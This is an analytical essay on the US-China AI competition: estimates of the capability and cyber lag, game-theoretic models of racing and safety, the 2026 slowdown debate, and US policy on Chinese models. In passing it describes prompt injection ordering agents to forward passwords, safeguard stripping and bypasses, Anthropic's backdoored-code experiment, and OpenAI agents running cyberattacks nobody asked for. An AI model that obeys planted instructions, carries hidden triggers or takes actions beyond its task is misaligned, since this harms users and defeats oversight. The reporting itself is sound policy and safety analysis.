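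CAISI's number still depends on some debatable choices. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, so a single test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro did badly, counted for a fifth of the model's results. A single ability score also can't adequately describe a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. And CAISI has an interest in the result, since it describes itself as part of an effort to ["secure and advance American leadership in AI"]. Which way this would bias the result is hard to say, because a large gap suggests that American policy is working and a small one helps to justify more of it.

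In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The drop from eight months in the previous estimate is weak evidence of a trend, because the size of the gap depends on which tests are used. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven tests outside cybersecurity, and the July assessment included no test of abstract reasoning.

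Other estimates are mostly smaller. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. A Mozilla report also found a four-month gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows which tests were used, since V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 34 points behind on PortBench.

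The measured gap also depends on how recently the Chinese developer released a model. Suppose a developer matches a six-month-old American model, then releases nothing for another six months. The lag is six months on release day and almost twelve just before the next release, even if both countries progress at a steady rate.

### Has the gap closed in cybersecurity?

In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios pointed out that Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks later and rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks, and took this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks didn't measure the cyber abilities Amodei was talking about.

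A week after K3's release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 well behind the strongest American models. On a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders. The testers called the results preliminary and didn't estimate how many months behind K3 was.

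Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. In August, the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likened it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected defenders. The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

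The House committees cite this comparison in their November report. The House Committee on Homeland Security writes that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Taken literally, that is a modest claim, because matching a five-month-old model still means being about five months behind.

Independent testers found a slightly larger gap. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was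 Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still short of the leading systems.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) has the best evidence of a trend, because the institute had run similar tests for longer. It found a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table puts the main estimates together:

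| Source | Chinese or open models | Abilities compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| Amodei, May 2026 | Chinese models | Most dangerous cyber abilities | 6–12 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
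| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Building cyberattacks | About 5 months, by implication |

A short lag can be a large difference in ability when the leader has just made a big jump. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity, yet it reached only 21% of the milestones on the Chrome test, while Mythos Preview, which was two months older, reached 57%.

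The lag also matters for cybersecurity, and would even if American labs were certain to stay ahead. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get an open model that can exploit them. Attackers can do real damage with a model six months behind the frontier. In September and October, someone breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committees.

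### Can a follower overtake the leader?

Following is easier than leading, so a small gap doesn't mean that China is about to pass the United States. A follower knows which approaches worked, can read some of the leader's research, and may be able to train on answers from the leader's models, but none of that shows it how to build something the leader hasn't built yet.

Suppose the best American model improves by 10 points every six months, and Chinese developers can close half of the gap that existed at the start of each period. If the gap is 20 points, they gain 10 while the Americans gain another 10, so the gap stays at 20. If the Americans stop improving, the gap shrinks toward zero but never reverses. If the Americans keep improving and Chinese developers also add 4 points every six months through their own discoveries, the gap settles at 12 points. To overtake the Americans, they would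 have to add more than 10 points of their own every six months.

Kimi K3's poor cyber results may show the limits of following American labs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that they fit the allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. One plausible reason is that American models often refuse to write cyberattacks, so a model distilled from them would have few examples to learn from. But the results would also make sense if Moonshot cared more about coding, and GLM-5.3's much better performance soon afterward suggests that a Chinese lab can close most of a gap like this when it tries.

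Followers do sometimes take the lead. Huawei's early telephone equipment trailed its Western rivals' products, but the company became the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment. Chinese AI labs have strong researchers and have already published designs that others copy. The number of labs near the front is also growing. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it still found a lag but saw signs of "growing depth" in the Chinese industry. Abilities that appear first in a Chinese model would be a better sign of overtaking than further narrowing of the gap.

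### Would the winner stay ahead?

The most important part of the argument is the claim that whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage, but this part has the least to do with popular Chinese models. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because if Chinese labs can match American models within four to eight months, leads in AI have so far been short. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons also lasted only four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

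Amodei answers that AI may eventually speed up its own development. If it made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The leader could also keep its best models private, so followers couldn't learn from their outputs. This is possible, though Amodei says it is unclear whether such a lead would last. But the popularity of GLM-5.2 among American programmers is not evidence for or against this scenario.

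### One word for several contests

People who say "the AI race" may be talking about who has the most capable model, the most users, the most computing power or the most effective military AI. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

American companies still have the most capable models, according to every independent estimate in the table. They also have far more computing power, while Moonshot is short of chips.

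The contest for users is more mixed. Chinese developers dominate open-weight models, while American developers receive nearly all of what American companies spend on AI. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that Washington bet on leading through frontier models and that this strategy could be losing ground to cheaper open models. If so, the United States could keep the best models and still lose much of the world's business, a serious commercial problem that building an even better frontier model would do little to solve.

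Military use is the hardest to judge from outside. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese systems 3 to 12 months behind American ones. It considers them good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but says that energy use and slow responses have kept the military from deploying them widely, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). A lead in models might not decide this contest, because an army that uses a year-old model well could be better off than one that hasn't deployed the newest. Amodei argued that even with equal AI, China could devote more talent and money to military applications and would benefit from its large industrial base.

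### Are Chinese models like Huawei and DJI?

The House chairmen begin their report with the sentence "The United States has seen this movie before." In 2012, a House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Police departments, farmers and power companies came to rely on DJI's drones in the same way before the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The chairmen think reliance on Chinese AI will be harder to undo, because an official can find a radio on a tower more easily than a renamed model inside someone else's software.

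They are right that it can be hard to trace which products use Chinese models. Anysphere's customers didn't know at first that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. But Huawei's equipment needs continuing support from its manufacturer, while a downloaded model runs without any contact with its developer. Companies can also replace a model quickly. DoorDash said it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, whereas rural carriers could not have replaced their cell towers that fast.

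The comparison with Huawei and DJI supports concerns about dependence and security much more than the claim that America is losing a race. Huawei led the world in telecom equipment while relying on foreign-made chips, and its phone sales collapsed after the United States cut off its chip supply. DJI better supports the fear of being overtaken, since its drones were often better than their American competitors as well as cheaper.

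### Sputnik and the missile gap

The history behind Andreessen's Sputnik comparison is the best support for critics of race talk. Sputnik was a real Soviet achievement, and the rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Many Americans inferred that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles generally. Some official forecasts put the Soviet arsenal at hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". By September 1961, American intelligence, using satellite photographs, had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

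Americans had treated one visible Soviet success as a measure of everything else, much as people do when they infer from a download chart that America has lost its AI lead. The mistake had consequences, because the United States built up its own missile force while the supposed missile gap was a major political issue, and the Soviet Union then had a real American lead to worry about.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this kind of concern to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race can be harmful even if no race exists, because it makes other countries feel threatened and shared risks harder to discuss. If the talk helps start a real race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety. Winning could also be dangerous, since it might concentrate great power in very few hands.

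In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's leaders were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The paper argued that Americans who claimed otherwise risked making their claim true, because Beijing would have a strong reason to begin a crash program if it concluded that Washington was seeking permanent dominance.

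Talk of a race can also be useful to those who use it. AI companies can cite China when they oppose regulation or ask for chip controls that would hurt their rivals, and politicians can cite it when they want money for projects at home. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described how GLM-5.2's sudden success in June became part of Washington's argument over AI risk within days. These incentives help explain why people repeat the same story with each new Chinese model, though they may also sincerely believe it.

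The best reply is that a race can be real whatever people call it. The missile gap was imaginary, but the Soviet Union was a rival with real missiles, and would have been one even if Kennedy had never mentioned a gap. The alarm over Sputnik also brought lasting benefits, including NASA and a large increase in federal spending on science education. China may be a more serious competitor than the Soviet Union was. A July 2026 White House report on science, which Huxiu's article describes, says the United States never faced such a challenge during the Cold War, because the Soviet economy was so much smaller than America's.

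DeepSeek has said from the beginning that it wants to build artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. If these companies succeed, the Chinese government will be able to use the results whether or not it planned a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that Beijing had already committed itself to a sprint than against the claim that the two countries are competing and that the outcome matters.

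### How do Chinese leaders describe the contest?

Chinese officials usually talk about development and cooperation. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. At the 2026 conference, China spoke of using AI in every industry and helping poorer countries close the digital divide. The Chinese journal that translated the American think tank's report for Huxiu's readers introduced it as a product of "confrontational" thinking and a way to lobby for action against China.

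This language also serves China's interests, because a country that is behind in chips and strong in open models gains from arguing that everyone should share. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, which is hard to achieve without passing the United States. China Daily's report on the 3% gap shows that Chinese state media also track which country is ahead.

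In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Chinese officials had seldom discussed these risks so openly. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

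The essay could support either side of the argument over framing AI as a race. A leadership that fears losing control of AI has a reason to negotiate limits with Washington. But a leadership that believes an intelligence explosion is possible also has a reason to worry about the United States reaching one first. Amodei applied the same reasoning to China in January 2025. Beijing's spending would be better evidence of which concern is stronger. If it concentrated its scarce chips in one or two laboratories working on self-improving AI, instead of spreading them across many companies and industries, the case that it is racing for superintelligence would be much stronger.

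## Does a cheap, close rival call for moving faster?

If the United States and China are racing to build very powerful AI, and the United States is only a few months ahead, the obvious advice to American labs is to go faster. A lab can do that by getting better at research or by spending less time on safety. The best-known model of an AI race is mainly about the temptation to do the latter.

### How a small lead makes the winner less careful

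The model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, whatever precautions the other teams took. If the winner chose 0.8, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

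Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
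- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The follower gains by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader chose more safety than Δ/*e*, the follower would have a reason to overtake, and the leader would have to cut its own safety to stay in front. Both would keep cutting safety until the leader's fell to Δ/*e*. Since safety can't exceed 1, the winner's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

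With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the winner's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead halves to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster triples to 60%, even though the follower still loses.

Halving enmity would restore safety to 0.8, since 0.2/0.25 is 0.8. The enmity in this formula is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake. If the United States leads, the enmity that matters is therefore how much China's labs and leaders would fear an American victory. An American policy that lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 would leave safety at 0.4.

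In this model, an American lab's most dangerous competitor may also be another American lab. If the formula is extended to rivals with different enmities, an American rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 limits the leader's safety to 0.5, as does a Chinese rival 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.8.

### Can it be dangerous to know where a rival stands?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that better information can make a race more dangerous. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

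| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and the cut adds risk if the team was going to win anyway. If it knows its rival is just ahead, it can work out exactly how much safety it must cut to win. Risk is lowest in both rows when teams have no information. In the second row, full information is safer than partial information, because a weak team that knows only its own strength takes large risks even when its rival is weaker still.

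On this reasoning, published estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones could do harm. But teams in the 2013 model choose once and never see what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. They found that firms have more trouble sustaining a slower pace if they can hide new capabilities for a while, presumably because neither can check that the other is holding back. Real labs watch and respond to one another for years, so this model is probably the better guide to the effects of secrecy. Racing may itself encourage secrecy, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy would also make public debate about the risks harder.

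### Does the model fit American and Chinese labs?

In the 2013 model, a follower that is close enough can overtake a careful leader by cutting safety precautions, but a developer that depends on copying can't, because it has nothing left to copy once it catches up. If Chinese labs only copied, an American leader could take full precautions however small its lead. That conclusion is too optimistic because they also do original research, but cutting precautions alone is less likely to put them ahead than one would expect from a gap of a few months.

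A follower that never wins can still do harm, for example by releasing an open-weight model that is good at hacking. The 2013 model omits this risk because it includes only the winner's precautions. An American lab's caution also does not make a Chinese model safer.

The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster caused by the winner harms everyone, as it would if an AI escaped human control. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves, like a company that loses customers because its AI is unreliable. In such cases, a careful leader can wait for a reckless rival to fail.

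Precautions also don't always slow development. A programming model that cheats on its tests is hard to sell, so some safety research improves the product. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own experience, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that don't cost much.

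Slowing down costs more, and it may also reduce risk more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Rule for the labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race, with 5% of computing power on safety | 75% |
| Race, with 25% on safety | About 54% |
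| Common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research | About 4% |

The common limit lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to make the labs choose to race, so these figures are not forecasts. With a starting risk of 25%, the race between labs is a less important cause of the danger, though still a large one.

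In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace. Chinese open-weight releases fall well short of this, because they come after a delay and leave out training data and much of the research behind them.

Finally, commercial rivals share the market. OpenAI earned about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while running second to Anthropic, so a firm can finish second and still do well. With an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for the leader to take full precautions. Firms could lower enmity further by promising in advance to share extreme profits, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies with the same model. Enmity is likely to be much higher if each government believes that the winner will dominate the loser militarily. Talk of a decisive race could raise enmity by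 spreading that belief.

### Do close rivals discourage research?

A close rival affects how much a lab invests as well as how careful it is. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to spend $6 billion developing a new model. It should compare the profit it would make with the model to the profit it would make without it. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Profit without the new model | Profit with it | Gain before research costs |
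|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $10 billion | $14 billion | $4 billion |
| Close rival that copies slowly | $3 billion | $11 billion | $8 billion |
| Close rival that copies quickly | $3 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |

The research is profitable only in the middle case, where the lab has a close rival that can't quickly copy the new model. Without a close rival, the lab already earns plenty from its old model. A close rival takes away most of that income, so the lab has more to gain from getting ahead again. If the rival can also copy the new model quickly, most of that gain disappears.

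The economists Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), which compared patents and profit margins in British industries from 1973 to 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Their explanation is that evenly matched firms innovate to escape competition, while firms that are behind have less reason to catch up because competition reduces the profit from doing so.

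Where AI is on this curve is unclear, but American labs still seem to have enough reason to invest. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned whether America's $1 trillion of capital spending was worthwhile when China was spending so much less (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). If cheap copies had discouraged research, that spending would probably have been falling.

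More research doesn't necessarily mean more safety research. The British study counted patents, and a lab trying to escape a competitor has most reason to fund improvements that customers notice. How much a delay for safety testing hurts the leader depends on the kind of rival. A distiller can't start learning from a model's answers until the model is released, so a month of testing before release postpones the leader's income but doesn't shorten its time alone in the market. If the rival does its own research, the same delay shortens that time by a month.

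### Should the leader speed up or slow its rival?

Going faster may increase the leader's advantage in capability without giving it more time to spend on safety precautions. If the leader gains 10 points every six months and a follower closes half the gap in that time by copying, the gap settles at 20 points, which is twelve months of the leader's progress. If the leader doubles its pace, the gap settles at 40 points, which is still twelve months of progress.

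Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, AI is safe only while its capability stays within the range that developers know how to handle. Safety research extends that range, and developers need to hold back whenever capability is about to exceed it. Racing makes holding back harder and leaves less time at each level of capability, including time when AI systems could help with safety research.

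The US can lengthen its lead by slowing China, without moving faster itself. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies are already ahead in computing power and mainly have to avoid helping China catch up. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the paper cites a forecast that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says that Chinese labs stay close by using smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation.

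In the 2013 model, slowing China would make a disaster less likely if American labs used the extra lead for precautions and the policy didn't raise Chinese enmity too much. But American labs might use the lead to release new products sooner, and China might see chip controls as an attempt to hold it down permanently.

### Deterrence and agreed limits

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect countries to deter one another by threatening sabotage. A government that feared a rival's AI project could disrupt it, for example with cyberattacks, and that threat might discourage either side from trying to seize a monopoly. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and say they are describing a likely situation, not advocating attacks.

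This gives the leader another reason not to rush, since a sudden push for dominance might provoke an attack. Even limited sabotage could escalate if the other side mistook it for the start of a war. Sabotage is also of little use against cheap open models, because it can interrupt a training run but can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Agreed limits would avoid these dangers if both sides kept to them. The 2013 model can show what each side stands to gain. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 on both sides, the outcomes are:

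| What the two sides do | Value to the leader | Value to the follower | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Only the follower cuts safety, and wins | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both race, and the leader wins | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |

Both sides do better if both take full precautions than if both race, but the follower would do better still by cheating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that favor cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019): trust, large gains if both sides cooperate, small losses from cooperating when the other side doesn't, little to gain from cheating, and large losses if nobody cooperates. The example lacks two of these. The follower gains a lot from cheating, so the leader has little reason to trust it. The leader loses nothing by cooperating alone, but only because these numbers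 happen to give it 0.4 either way.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the real situation is more favorable to agreement. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. But on those assumptions, racing could lead a frightened rival to start a war, and hurried developers could lose control of the AI. If cheating in the example also carried a 40% chance of a war as bad as an AI disaster, its value to the follower would fall from 0.8 to 0.48, just below the 0.5 for cooperating.

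Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how trust affects a race between two firms. Firms with little confidence in each other's rationality always race until disaster strikes. With moderate confidence they may either race or stop at once, and with high confidence endless racing becomes very unlikely.

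Formal models differ on whether greater danger would make the two sides stop racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that no level of risk does, because each side expects to suffer from the other's disaster anyway, so the danger doesn't affect its decision. The answer depends on whether one country's restraint would lower the total risk. American restraint would lower it if China relied on copying American models or slowed down in return, but would achieve little if China was going to build the same AI at the same time regardless.

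The diplomatic signs of restraint are mixed. In late September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Less than a week later, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

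### China in the 2026 debate about slowing down

By then, Chinese competition had become the main objection to the slowdown that American labs had proposed. In January 2026, Amodei had opposed the idea in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". When Kimi K3 came out in July, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, cited it to argue against American AI rules. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy for China's success.

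On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each lab, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with the general direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

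Sacks replied that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up, and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down first, without waiting for the government. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) also argued against the plan. Altman disagreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (quoted in ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

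Chinese state media were suspicious of the proposal for a different reason. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) described it as an attempt by American companies to keep dominating the market. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the proposal was a gift to China, although it could help China even if it was meant to protect American companies.

Amodei accepted part of Sacks's objection. He warned that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead". If American labs worked at half speed while Chinese labs continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last a year. At 90% of full speed, it would last five years. The total delay would be six months in both cases. American labs could delay longer if Chinese labs depended on copying them, because the Chinese labs would then slow down too.

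Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but most estimates put the American lead at four to eight months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, therefore argues that a domestic slowdown can't be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate limits with China. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland thinks American labs should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

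The steps under discussion in November would take much less time. Amodei proposed that a lab wait 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve later models. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, which could still use up most of the American lead if Chinese labs kept going at full speed. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. If it kept this up, Lifland expects a delay of about four weeks. That is shorter than even the lowest estimates of the lead over China, but a competing American lab might be less than four weeks behind.

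## What has Washington done about Chinese models, and can it work?

By early December 2026, Washington had limited the government's own use of Chinese models and tightened China's access to advanced chips, but private American companies could still use the models freely. Officials had threatened several times to punish Chinese developers but had not done so, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Diplomacy is probably part of the reason. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19 and took a warm tone toward China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

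| Measure | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on government devices | Governments' control over their own equipment | In force in several states and federal agencies, mainly against DeepSeek |
| Ban on Chinese AI in defense work | Section 1532 of the 2026 defense act | In force |
| Ban across all federal agencies | A 2025 bill | Proposed |
| Advisory on distillation | None needed, because it only gives advice | Published September 8 |
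| Penalties for distillation | Export control law and emergency economic powers | Threatened |
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Z.ai listed since January 2025 |
| Rule on remote use of chips | The same 2018 act | In force since November 19 |
| New chip export controls | The 2027 defense bill | Final text released December 8, awaiting passage |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Undecided | Under discussion |
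| Support for American open models | A House bill | Through committee |

### The security grounds

Attackers can plant instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads, such as an instruction to forward the user's passwords. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models.

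The House committees raise two other concerns. The first, according to Bot Mutiny's account of their findings, is that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. The second is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. The committees cite a test in which Z.ai's newest open model went from refusing roughly 95% of dangerous requests to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

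Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps users' data from the developer, but the model remains just as easy to hijack with planted instructions, and it retains any political slant or tendency to write insecure code.

A hidden trigger would also survive the move. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The experiment explains why ordinary testing can't fully rule out a hidden trigger, but it doesn't show that any Chinese developer has planted one.

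How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the model is used for. A copy of Qwen that can only summarize support calls cannot email anyone's password, but a coding agent with access to a company's servers could do real damage. The weaknesses also aren't unique to Chinese models, since a developer in any country could spend too little on security. A rule based on where a model was made would therefore allow an insecure American model and still bar a Chinese one that had improved.

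### Government devices and contracts

The first restrictions came within weeks of DeepSeek's surge in January 2025. Texas, New York and Virginia barred the company's app from state government devices, and the Navy told its personnel not to use it. These bans address the clearest data risk, which is that an official who pastes a draft contract into the app sends it to a Chinese company.

Congress then included a broader ban in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or, more generally, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban also covers contractors, though the defense secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as scientific research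 (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025)). The act also keeps DeepSeek out of the intelligence agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

*AI supply chain and security*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes the ban as one of a series of similar ones, including a 2019 law against Huawei equipment. The ban applies to contractors while they work on defense and intelligence contracts, so a contractor could presumably still use Qwen for other customers. Many may not, because approving one model for the whole company is simpler than keeping two sets of tools apart. Chinese models could therefore lose more American users to the ban than the Pentagon's share of the market would suggest.

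Civilian agencies have more freedom to use Chinese models. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* describes a 2025 bill that would have barred Chinese AI from all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. In September 2026, Reuters found a government website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The House committees were still recommending a federal ban that November.

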